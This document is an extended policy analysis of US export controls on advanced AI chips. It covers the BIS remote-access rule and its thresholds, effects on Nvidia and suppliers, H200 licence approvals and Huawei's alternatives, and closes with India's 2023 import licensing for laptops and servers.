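WilmerHale calls the limit "notably low", and it is lower than earlier American figures. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Ninety-five servers with eight H100s each are just over the limit and draw about one megawatt.

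The limit still leaves a renter enough computing power for serious work. On 758 H100s, DeepSeek's final training run for V3 would have taken about 153 days. A firm at the limit with DeepSeek's skills could therefore train, in about five months, a model that would have been among the best in the world at the end of 2024. Leading laboratories now use far more computing power, so the renter would remain well behind them.

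The limit is small for a cloud company. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed, 758 H100s running all year bring in about $13.3 million. An operator reaches the limit when it earns that much from its Chinese customers combined.

### Whose computing counts

According to WilmerHale, the rule counts the total computing power that all covered companies receive at one data centre or across "linked" ones, rather than what each company uses. Suppose a hundred small Chinese firms each rent one eight-chip H100 server from the same operator. Together they have 800 chips, or 12.7 million TPP, so the operator needs a licence even though none of its customers could train a large model.

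Data centres count as linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. Holland & Knight notes that digital connections count as well as physical ones, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing its chips among several buildings. But cloud companies also connect their sites for ordinary reasons, such as keeping a service running when one site fails. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese and other covered customers from the rest. This would make their exposure easier to calculate, but some machines would stand idle while jobs queued for others.

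The definition of a covered company also includes firms that few people would call Chinese. Volvo Cars is based in Sweden, but its parent company, Geely, is based in Hangzhou, so chips that Volvo rents to develop driver-assistance software count towards its supplier's 12 million.

Holland & Knight explains that the requirement also extends to a data centre whose customer has no Chinese parent but trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. Training models for a Chinese company is an obvious way round the rule, and BIS had reason to close it. Providing models is a much broader category that, read literally, could include a software firm in Jakarta that sells its AI translation service to the local branch of a Chinese bank.

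The rule requires no licence for computing that serves only "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products and content for users, provided that the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Online shops and social media companies run such systems on a large scale, and BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat. Greenberg Traurig points out that the definition excludes any system that also generates new text, images, audio, video or software. A shop that uses one model both to choose products and to write a sentence about each falls outside the exemption. Crash simulation, film effects and drug research also fall outside it, because BIS exempted only recommenders.

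Some cases make the pattern of errors clearer. They assume H100s, and "covered" means that someone needs a licence.

| Case | Covered? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese laboratory rents 2,000 chips from one Malaysian data centre to train a model | Yes | the intended catch |
| A hundred small Chinese firms rent eight chips each from one operator | Yes | over-inclusion |
| A Malaysian hospital buys one eight-chip server | Yes, because of its location | over-inclusion |
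| A Chinese laboratory rents 700 chips from each of five large, unconnected operators | No, unless BIS notifies the suppliers | under-inclusion |
| A Chinese laboratory rents 2,000 chips in Texas | No | under-inclusion |

The last row follows from the law behind the rule. National Law Review explains that chips in an American data centre have not left the country, so nobody has exported or transferred them. American officials may be less concerned about this, because they can inspect a data centre in Texas and order it to stop. But this difference in treatment gives data centres in the United States an advantage over those in Malaysia in competing for the same Chinese customers.

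### Checking the customer's customers

A chip seller usually knows who is buying the chips but not who will use them remotely. BIS therefore expects the seller to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot supply enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that even when no licence is necessary, the supplier must tell the recipient that a later change of use may require one.

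The checks affect far more companies than the licence requirement does. A German data centre with no Chinese customers must still be able to show that it has none before buying H100s. Most large operators already screen customers against sanctions lists, so the extra work is mainly tracing ownership and recording how much computing each customer has.

Ownership checks are most likely to hurt ordinary business. The licence requirement depends on headquarters, but sellers are also expected to ask about any "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the covered places. According to the preamble, this is meant to stop Chinese companies from using spin-offs and restructurings to avoid the rule. But it leaves sellers unsure how to treat a Singaporean start-up with a Chinese investor who holds a tenth of the shares. Law firms also differ on the test. Most refer to the headquarters of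 a company or its ultimate parent, while Jones Day includes entities "owned or controlled by" people in China. A cautious operator will turn the start-up away, because the start-up's business is worth less to it than a steady supply of chips.

BIS had already tried a version of this idea in its January 2026 rule, which allowed some sales to China under licence and required the buyer to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). That condition applied to named buyers who had applied for a licence. The November rule extends customer checks to data centres anywhere outside the United States that want covered chips.

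### Was large-scale renting already illegal?

In the preamble to the rule, BIS also reinterpreted its 2023 control on chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China. It wrote that the control "is not, and has never been" limited to cases where the Chinese company receives the chips. On this reading, exporters have needed a licence since 2023 if a Chinese company bought the chips through someone else, or if it was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS advised companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves.

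This second test has no minimum size. A small operator with 100 H100s is far below 12 million TPP, but if one Chinese customer uses 60 of them, the chips may count as exported for that customer.

BIS's reading is plausible in the clearest cases. If a Chinese company orders 10,000 chips through a partner, pays for the building and uses every chip, it is natural to say that the partner imported them for that company. It would be odd if the licence requirement depended on whose name was on the delivery note.

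The history weakens BIS's case, however. The bureau had said for years that renting computing power was outside its rules, and it did not say in 2023 that its view had changed. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to cloud services, apparently because it thought the law had to change first. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it has not become law. Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past deployments "contestable", and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access.

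The 2009 advice and the 2023 control conflict less than they seem to, because the advice was about the service of providing computing power and the control was about the export of chips. A cloud company with thousands of customers could rely on the advice, but an operator that had built a data centre around one Chinese client might have broken the control. Many data centres in Southeast Asia probably fall between these two cases, and their owners must decide whether to report something their lawyers had told them was legal.

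The new limit is easier to defend legally than the reinterpretation, because it applies to future conduct and companies have had notice. WilmerHale still doubts that current law gives BIS the authority to impose all of it. A court could accept that BIS may control what happens to an exported chip but reject a licence requirement for the service itself.

### Five countries and a halt in shipments

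The rule's other main control is a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their intended use. BIS imposed it because of the risk of diversion. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt.

The rule is most over-inclusive where it uses a national border as a crude proxy for diversion. A hospital in Kuala Lumpur that wants a single server now needs a licence, unless one of the few surviving exceptions applies, because some other company in Malaysia may have sent chips to China. The exemption for American companies has a practical basis, as US authorities can easily reach their parent companies, but it means that a Malaysian cloud company must wait for a decision while an American competitor in the same country does not. BIS could reduce the harm by granting licences quickly, but the rule sets no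 target for how long that should take.

The immediate effect went beyond what the text required. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*, relays a Financial Times report that Nvidia had stopped shipments and that Dell, Super Micro and other server makers had been told to suspend deliveries to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia. Lenders also suspended credit for Aolani, a cloud company that operates in the region.

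Part of this was compliance. From 19 November a supplier could not start a new shipment to a Singaporean company without a licence, and no supplier could have had one on the first day. Suppliers could still lawfully deliver to American-owned buyers, and could complete deliveries already on their way by 21 December. If they stopped these too, it was out of caution. The rule does not require lenders to do anything, so the loss of credit reflects their judgement that borrowers without new chips, or with Chinese tenants who may have to leave, are less likely to repay.

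Nvidia had particular reasons not to test how much the rule allows. In early November, before the rule came out, it told data centre operators that at least 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. BIS later set almost the same threshold, at half of a data centre's computing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November following scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. By the end of the month Nvidia had reinstated him and expanded its export-control programmes, as Dille (2026) reports in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*, and he was about to testify to Congress.

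SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. This figure does not measure over-inclusion, because it combines delays, which a licence may end, with cancellations, and because some of the lost business must be the large-scale renting by Chinese companies that the government wanted to stop. It would be more useful if it separated Chinese customers from everyone else.

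### The arguments for and against

The government's main argument is that without such a rule the limits in 3A090 mean little, because Chinese buyers held to an H20 could rent as many H100s as they like. BIS adds that advanced models can help with weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The concern extends to running models as well as training them, which helps to explain why the limit is far below the size of a modern training cluster.

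Nvidia lobbied against the rule and argued that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States, The Tech Portal reports. A good argument of this kind is that an operator can cut off a rented chip in a minute and American officials can ask who is using it, whereas a chip in a Chinese warehouse is beyond their reach. Lawful renting also made smuggling less attractive. National Law Review asks why anyone would divert chips to China when they could apparently sell the computing power there legally. If so, the rule will increase demand for smuggled chips by making renting harder. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move training to China and keep running finished models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

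The strength of this objection depends on how many chips smugglers can supply. If they can replace only a small share of the rented chips, the rule reduces China's total computing power despite the extra smuggling. If the SemiAnalysis estimate of 1.5 gigawatts is right, they can supply a great deal, and the rule needs much better border enforcement to achieve its aim.

In 2022, China's foreign ministry called the first chip controls an abuse of export measures, and the government has objected to the whole policy since. The Korea Times reports that BIS released the new rule on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet President Xi Jinping.

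Critics in Washington also objected to how the rule came about. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. WilmerHale takes the unusual wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. BIS must decide the licence applications, and it is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

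Governments in the region have reason to act because the United States has threatened import restrictions and stricter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Comparing the two can help reveal missing chips, because chips that leave a building stop drawing electricity there. A data centre that has imported 8,000 H100s in 1,000 servers should draw up to 10 megawatts when they are busy. If it draws only two, the machines are either idle or have been moved, and an inspector can find out which without asking who the customers are.

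## Do controls push buyers to other suppliers, and who pays?

A Chinese company that can neither buy nor rent an American chip can still look for a supplier outside the reach of US rules. Economists have measured this substitution for controls on named companies, but hardly at all for technical limits like those in 3A090. The fullest study is *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It found that Chinese companies under US controls replaced their American suppliers, but the American suppliers did not replace their Chinese customers.

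### American suppliers after a listing

BIS keeps lists of foreign organisations that American exporters must treat with care. The best known is the Entity List, whose members can buy controlled goods only with a licence, which BIS usually refuses. Crosignani and colleagues collected the 732 Chinese organisations on three such lists by hand and matched them with a commercial database of supply relationships. They found 92 listed customers and 358 American suppliers, 176 of which were dealing with a customer around the time BIS listed it.

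They then compared each affected supplier with companies of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China, but not to a listed customer. The comparison ran from three years before a listing to three years after. Because both groups sold to China, general shocks such as the tariffs of 2018 and 2019 should have affected them alike. But the method cannot remove influences specific to the listed companies. These include Huawei, a telecommunications company that also designs AI chips, and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, and Beijing had its own reasons for wanting both to depend less on foreign suppliers.

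Affected suppliers stopped selling to listed customers, as the controls intend. They also ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers and began 60 to 68 per cent fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared liability if an unlisted customer resold the goods to a listed one, or expected BIS to list more companies soon. Much of the abandoned trade was presumably still legal, so a control on 92 customers affected more trade than it restricted. But over the whole period, the average affected supplier ended only about one relationship with an unlisted Chinese customer every two years.

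The suppliers did not make up the loss elsewhere. Three years later, they had no more American customers than before, and customers in Europe and the rest of Asia did not account for a larger share of the total. Their revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and their staff by 6.6 per cent compared with similar companies, and their operating profit fell by a quarter of its usual level. Banks gave them smaller loans at higher interest rates. Their spending on plant and equipment did not change significantly.

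Shareholders lost as well. Within 20 days of a listing, an affected supplier's shares stood 2.5 per cent lower than general market movements would predict, a loss of $857 million for the average company. Multiplying by the 156 suppliers with usable share prices gives the study's headline figure of $130 billion. That figure reflects what investors expected the listings to cost within the first few weeks, and some of the fall may be a response to the bad news about relations with China that came with a listing. The revenue figure is probably too high as well, because Crosignani and colleagues dropped 17 cases in which a customer's first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's shares most. This tilts the sample towards suppliers that a listing damaged, although they report similar but less precise results with those cases included.

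### What the Chinese customers did

Listed Chinese companies found new Chinese suppliers, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed while the American share fell. They also seem to have bought more from their existing foreign suppliers. After BIS listed a Chinese company, its suppliers outside the United States earned more revenue, especially those in allied countries, and so gained part of what American suppliers lost. In the study's example, ASML, the Dutch maker of machines that print circuits on silicon, sold more of them to listed Chinese firms until the Dutch government restricted exports several years later.

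Counts of supplier relationships show that listed companies found someone to buy from, but not how good the replacements were. A company that replaces an American chip with a Chinese one half as fast still has the same number of suppliers.

The results carry over to AI chips only in part, because the share-price and accounting data end in 2022 and the relationship data in 2023. A threshold is also harder to study than a list, because it affects every buyer in a country and only a handful of sellers, leaving no similar but unaffected company to compare with Nvidia. Later work therefore relies on models. In *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade*, a Federal Reserve working paper, a government that cares only about consumption gains nothing from controls, so the case for them has to rest on security. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies,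 models what happens if American chip makers lose the Chinese market. In the model, their revenue falls, which reduces the research spending that funds the next generation of chips. The estimated harm depends on how much revenue the model assumes they lose.

### Nvidia's loss on the H20

A seller can lose money on a chip made to comply with controls, as Nvidia did with the H20, which it had slowed to fit the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the government imposed a licence requirement on the H20, citing the risk that the chip would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia learned soon afterwards that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). The restriction also covered AMD's MI308, a similar chip for the Chinese market.

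Nvidia reported a charge of $4.5 billion, about a tenth of that quarter's revenue, for unsold H20 chips and for parts it had committed to buy. A customer outside China later bought about $650 million worth of the chips. The rest were hard to sell because buyers in countries such as the United States and Germany could get the much faster H100. A company that designs a chip to fall just under the export limit for one country bears the risk that the limit will change after it has built up stock.

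Nvidia's lasting loss was in sales. It had earned $17.1 billion from customers in China, including Hong Kong, in its financial year to January 2025, or 13 per cent of its revenue. In the quarter to October 2025 it sold only about $50 million of H20s, and Jensen Huang said that month that its share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. Yet its total revenue that quarter was a record $57 billion, 62 per cent more than a year earlier. Unlike the suppliers in the New York study, Nvidia had other customers waiting, and it could supply them using factory capacity that would have gone into chips for China. Its lost profit was therefore smaller than its lost Chinese revenue. Nvidia has not yet had the fall in total revenue that, in ITIF's account, leads to less research, but a smaller chip maker could, as could Nvidia itself if demand elsewhere weakens.

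### Beijing's curbs on American chips

By the autumn of 2025, the American licence requirement was no longer the only thing keeping H20s out of China. In July the US government had said it would allow sales again. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip, which Nvidia denied. Press reports over the following months described further steps:

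- In August, officials urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.
- In September, the regulator told the largest internet companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a server card that Nvidia had made for China.
- In November, the government ordered new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and those less than 30 per cent complete to remove foreign ones.

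Nvidia's finance chief said large H20 orders had not come in because of geopolitics and stronger competition in China. Attributing all of the fall in Nvidia's Chinese sales to US controls would therefore overstate their effect in the months after July. But Washington also influenced Beijing's curbs. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had taken offence when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Buyers who have seen one chip become subject to licensing without warning also have good reason to avoid depending on the next.

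### Approved but not delivered

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has about the peak speed of an H100 but more memory, and that the government would collect a 25 per cent fee. Nvidia planned to ship 40,000 to 80,000 of the chips from stock before mid-February, according to a Reuters report cited in Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). But on 24 February the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

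Some H200 chips had reached China by the summer. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He described the amount reaching mainland China and Hong Kong as a "very small quantity" but gave no number (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

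The approvals were far larger. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the export control law to publish the licence applications, which date from December 2025 to May 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that 3.4 million chips were requested and more than 879,000, about a quarter, were approved. The table combines the allocations to the largest named buyers and two smaller ones, as reported in Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*.

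| Buyer | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| ByteDance | about 150,000 |
| Didi | 99,780 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military. Together they account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 per cent. Several pairs of buyer and seller have the same figure of 75,000, which looks like a ceiling on each pair.

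Nobody has published a count of deliveries. Mathur notes that the orders he lists are marked "not shipped" in the documents, and Reuters could not establish how many approvals led to exports. Nvidia said that its licences came with strict conditions and limited volumes, and that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China. The nearly 900,000 chips in press headlines are therefore the number BIS allowed, and according to Kessler a tiny fraction of them had reached China by mid-July.

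At an assumed $25,000 a chip, the approved quantity would be worth about $22 billion, more than Nvidia's Chinese revenue in its best year before the H20 restriction. The government's fee would be $5.5 billion, so the US Treasury also forgoes money if the chips aren't exported.

American licenses for Nvidia's H200 chips did not restore the trade with China, and shipments remain minimal. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, attributes this to continued scrutiny in both Washington and Beijing. The published documents do not show how much each government's scrutiny contributed, because an order can fail over an American condition, a Chinese instruction or a buyer's doubts about price.

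### What Chinese factories can make

Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese alternative. A July 2025 congressional letter, reported in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, put SMIC's expected output for that year at 200,000 Ascend 910B chips and the number of AI processors that American companies planned to deploy at over 14 million. The SMIC figure is based on the assumption that its output would match the previous year's. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei's plan for 2026 was to make about 600,000 of the newer 910C, which joins two 910B dies in one package. No reliable count of 2026 output has appeared.

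Market figures look better for the Chinese companies. The research firm IDC counted about 820,000 AI chips from Chinese brands in 2024, roughly 30 per cent of those sold in China. IDC counted by brand, so the total includes weaker chips and chips made abroad, and does not measure what China could produce by itself.

Two shortages hold back Ascend production. SMIC cannot buy ASML's most advanced printing machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, so it exposes each fine layer several times with older ones, which takes longer and spoils more chips. High-bandwidth memory is also scarce because Korean companies make most of the world's supply and US rules restrict its separate sale to China. These controls on machines and components work against the chip controls in one respect, because they stop Huawei from meeting the demand for Ascends that the limit on Nvidia's sales creates.

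American officials disagreed about how far Huawei had come. A letter to Lutnick from the House Select Committee on China (2025) quotes a press report that White House officials had found Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 to perform as well as Nvidia's NVL72, and that this helped persuade them to allow the H200. Huawei's machine does have the higher peak speed, at about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second against 180 quadrillion for Nvidia's. But it uses 384 chips to Nvidia's 72, and SemiAnalysis estimated that it draws nearly four times the power.

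John Moolenaar, who chairs the committee, had a stronger objection. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, he argued that Huawei had used shell companies to illegally obtain the parts for this chip from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers. He expected its next chip to be a step backwards once Huawei had to rely on Chinese factories. Huawei's plans fit this, with the Ascend 950, due in 2026, having a TPP of 8,000, about a third below the 910C's 12,500.

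AI developers in China mostly chose American hardware while they could get it. The Center for a New American Security found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips (*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, 2025). Software is part of the reason. Most AI programs are written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving them to Huawei's Ascend chips takes months of work. The count covers only training, and a slower chip is less of a handicap for running finished models.

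### Would China have built them anyway?

Trump defended the H200 decision by saying that the sales would cut demand for Chinese chips and help American companies stay ahead. The reasoning is that controls give Huawei customers it could not otherwise have won. Each large customer brings Huawei revenue for research, and engineers who find and fix faults in Huawei's software.

Opponents reply that China was already pursuing its own chips. The Congressional Research Service noted in September 2025 that Chinese policy already sought self-reliance and restricted foreign companies' access to the market as domestic ones caught up. The dates support this. Beijing set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, and Huawei announced the Ascend 910 in October 2018, seven months before BIS listed the company and four years before 3A090. *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026),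 from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington policy institute, adds that the H200s would help the Chinese military as well as industry by filling a gap that domestic chips leave.

These positions are less opposed than they sound. A government can pay for a chip factory, but Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to rewrite their software for Huawei's chips before the controls. Beijing's policy is probably why an alternative existed in 2022, and the American controls are part of the reason private companies began to buy it.

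An H200 displaces a Chinese chip only if Huawei has chips left to sell. The 200,000 Ascend 910Bs expected for 2025 have a combined peak speed of about 78 quintillion 16-bit operations a second. The approved American chips would have at least 870 quintillion, eleven times as much, even if none were faster than an H200. If Huawei sells everything it can make, American sales add to China's computing power without taking sales from Huawei in the short term. Trump's argument then depends on the prospect of losing customers to Nvidia discouraging Chinese investment in the longer run. Beijing can offset that by ordering state-funded data centres to buy Chinese chips, as it did in November 2025.

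Comparing AI chips with server processors could separate the effect of the controls from that of Chinese policy. Beijing has pushed its agencies to replace American versions of both, but American companies can sell most ordinary server processors in China without a licence. If Chinese suppliers' share of both markets rises at the same pace, industrial policy is the likelier cause. A faster rise for AI chips would point to the 3A090 controls, provided the two products are equally hard to copy.

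Chinese companies renting computing power in Malaysia were not subject to Beijing's import curbs, and until November 2026 they could lawfully use Nvidia's chips there. They sought out those chips, which suggests that Chinese companies buy Ascend chips at home largely because they have to. This does not show whether Washington or Beijing is forcing them to.

The licence records might show how far the American control pushes buyers to Huawei's Ascend chips, if the Commerce Department added deliveries to them. BIS approved some buyers and not others in the same months, under the same Chinese rules. If the refused buyers went on to order many more Ascends than the buyers who received H200s, the difference would be a fair estimate of the control's effect, after adjusting for how BIS chose between them. So far hardly any buyers have received H200s, so this comparison isn't possible yet.

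## What happened when India and others required licences to import computers?

In August 2023 India required a licence for almost every commercial import of a laptop, tablet or server, wherever the machine came from. The government postponed the requirement after one day, and by the time the rule took effect in November, the licence had become an online authorisation. The largest importers obtained it on the first day, and annual imports barely changed. Indonesia went ahead with a comparable rule in 2024, and within ten weeks about 26,000 containers were waiting in its ports. Brazil kept most foreign small computers out for more than a decade. China used a narrower method in 2025, when officials who wanted fewer American chips in the country's data centres told particular companies what not to buy.

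### The notification of 3 August 2023

The Directorate General of Foreign Trade (DGFT), the part of India's commerce ministry that sets import conditions, marks most goods in the tariff schedule as "Free". Importers need a licence for those it marks "Restricted". DGFT's *Amendment in Import Policy of Items under HSN 8471 of Chapter 84* (2023) moved seven tariff lines from "Free" to "Restricted" with immediate effect. It gave no reason and made no exception for goods already at sea. Laptops that had left Shanghai in late July would have needed a licence on arrival, though their owner had had no reason to apply for one. Bloomberg reported the next day that Apple, Samsung and HP had stopped sending laptops and tablets to India.

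On 4 August, DGFT's *Amendments to Notification No. 23/2023 dated 03.08.2023* (2023) postponed the licence requirement to 1 November, letting importers clear goods without a licence until 31 October.

The first notification already contained several exemptions, and the government added more in October:

- Travellers could bring in computers under the ordinary baggage rules.
- Anyone could order one laptop, tablet, all-in-one or ultra-small computer from abroad by post or courier, paying any duty. This did not extend to servers.
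- A company could import up to 20 machines per consignment for research, testing or repair. It could not sell them, and afterwards it had to destroy or re-export them.
- A computer that formed an essential part of larger equipment needed no licence. BQ Prime's *Government Notifies New Licencing Norms For Import Of Laptops, Tablets* gives the example of a laptop supplied with an MRI scanner. A server that was itself the main equipment did not qualify.
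- From October, private firms could import without authorisation on behalf of the government for defence and security. So could buyers of machines made in India's special economic zones, which count as foreign territory for customs purposes.

The research exemption limits the number of machines but not their computing power. A laboratory could import 20 servers for testing, each with eight H100s (about $4.8 million of chips at $30,000 apiece), while a shopkeeper needed a licence to import two laptops.

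### From a student's laptop to a mainframe

The seven lines cover most of heading 8471, the customs heading for computers. The products in the last column are typical examples.

| Tariff line | Description in the schedule | Products |
|---|---|---|
| 84713010, 84713090 | Portable machines: personal computer; other | laptops, tablets |
| 84714110, 84714190 | Micro computer; other | all-in-one desktops |
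| 84714120 | Large or mainframe computer | a bank's central computer |
| 84714900 | Machines presented as systems | a computer shipped together with its separate units |
| 84715000 | Processing units | servers, desktop towers, mini-PCs |

Customs codes don't distinguish computers by speed, so the last line covers both a server full of H100s and the mini-PC behind a shop's till.

DGFT seems to have noticed the problem, because the condition attached to the seven lines names only five products: laptops, tablets, all-in-one computers, ultra small form factor computers and servers. An ordinary desktop tower falls under one of the lines but is not among the five products, so it presumably remained free to import. The notification doesn't define "ultra small form factor", so customs officers had to decide whether a compact tower was small enough to need a licence.

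Laptops and other personal computers accounted for most of India's IT hardware imports. Deccan Herald's *US, Korea raise concerns on India's decision to impose import restrictions* puts imports of them at $5.33 billion in the financial year to March 2023. India Seatrade News gives $8.8 billion for all IT hardware. If the two figures use the same definitions, the other $3.5 billion was spent on servers, desktops and other hardware.

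India also needed servers for its own AI programme. In 2024 the government approved 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion) for the programme over five years, which The New Indian Express' *US–India trade deal set to boost US's ICT exports to India* (2026) describes as mainly for buying graphics processors. By early 2026 the country had more than 38,000 graphics processors and similar chips under the programme. Anyone importing those chips inside finished servers needed permission from one part of the government to supply a programme funded by another.

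### Security or industry?

On 4 August the junior minister for information technology, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, defended the rule on social media, writing that it was not a return of the "license raj", the system of permits that governed Indian business until the 1990s. He said it aimed to ensure "trusted hardware and systems", reduce dependence on imports and increase domestic manufacturing, according to India Today NE's *India's decision to introduce licence requirement for laptops, PC import* (2023). India Today NE's *Government imposes restrictions on laptop, tablet, and PC imports* quotes Ali Akhtar Jafri, a former head of India's hardware industry association, as saying "It's not a nudge, it's a push". He said the measure was meant to move manufacturing to India.

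The security concern also had some basis. China supplied $5.1 billion of the $8.8 billion of hardware, or 58 per cent, and Indian and Chinese troops had fought on the border in 2020. But the rule addressed the concern poorly. It treated a laptop from Taiwan exactly like one from China. Under the authorisation that followed, importers had to state the quantity and value of the goods, which don't show whether a machine has hidden functions. India already had a better model in its 2021 telecoms rules, which let network operators connect new equipment only if it comes from sources the government has approved as trusted.

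The rule's treatment of parts is the best evidence of its purpose. EY's *DGFT amends Import Policy Conditions for import of computers, laptops, tablets and servers* (2023) notes that spares, assemblies and components remained free of restrictions. A Chinese motherboard could therefore enter India without a licence, and an Indian factory could put it in a case and sell it as a local product. This makes sense if the aim is to bring assembly to India, but it makes sense for security only if somebody in India inspects the parts, which the notification did not require.

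India could not easily protect its computer makers by raising tariffs, the usual method, because it had joined the Information Technology Agreement of 1996, whose members promise not to charge customs duty on computers. *India, US to increase trade in GPUs* (Aryan, 2026) quotes a data-centre association complaining of import duties of 20 to 28 per cent on servers with graphics processors, but that figure probably includes the sales tax that India collects at the border. The government's remaining options were subsidies and import licensing. In May 2023 it had announced a subsidy of 17,000 crore rupees (about $2 billion) for companies that made computers in India, and it was still taking applications when it issued the licensing rule.

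### The online authorisation

On 14 October 2023 the commerce secretary, Sunil Barthwal, said that there were "no restrictions as such" and that the government only wanted to monitor imports. India Today NE's *India eases import restrictions on laptops and computers, shifts focus to monitoring* (2023) reported this as the end of the licence requirement. Five days later DGFT published the details of its "Import Management System". An importer applies online, states the quantity and value of the goods, and receives an authorisation to show at customs. Importers could apply as often as they liked, and the first authorisations ran until 30 September 2024.

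An importer could change the quantity on an authorisation as long as the total value stayed the same. With a $1 million authorisation, a firm could switch from 2,000 laptops at $500 to 1,000 at $1,000 without a new application. The value limit could still restrict imports if prices rose, since a 20% increase would cut the number of machines covered by a sixth.

On 1 November the Indian government approved more than 100 applications, including those of Apple, Dell and Lenovo, for imports worth nearly $10 billion, India Seatrade News reported. Officials couldn't have examined that much hardware in a day, and were instead registering importers and their plans.

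The August rule survived in law, though. DGFT's notices still call the goods "restricted", and the directorate reserves the right to change or withdraw the procedure at any time. The government can turn the register into a quota without passing a new rule, by approving less than importers ask for. Reuters reported in October 2024 that officials were considering such limits for the following year, but the government renewed the existing system instead.

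Indian industry and US officials probably both contributed to the retreat. Industry objected at once, and Reuters later reported, based on internal American emails, that US officials had lobbied against the rule.

### Imports, prices and local assembly

India's rule was aimed at IT hardware, imports of which came to about $2.2 billion a quarter. Early coverage mentioned a quarterly figure of $19.7 billion, but that was for electronics imports as a whole, including many products the rule did not cover.

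Imports of this hardware fell about 5 per cent, from $8.8 billion in the year to March 2023 to $8.4 billion in the year to March 2024. The second figure comes from Vajiram & Ravi's *Govt Extends Import Management System (IMS) for Electronic Devices* (2024), a news summary for Indian civil service exam candidates. A change this small is hard to attribute to the rule. Imports of laptops and personal computers had fallen 28 per cent the year before, from $7.37 billion to $5.33 billion, when no licence was required and the pandemic boom in home computers was ending.

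The same summary compares the $8.4 billion with an authorisation limit of about $9.5 billion, but the two figures cover different periods, so the comparison probably overstates how much of the limit was used. Importers needed no authorisation for the first seven months of that financial year, so at an even pace only about $3.5 billion of the imports came in under the new system. Over the eleven months for which the authorisations were valid, that pace would have used about $7.7 billion, roughly four-fifths of the limit.

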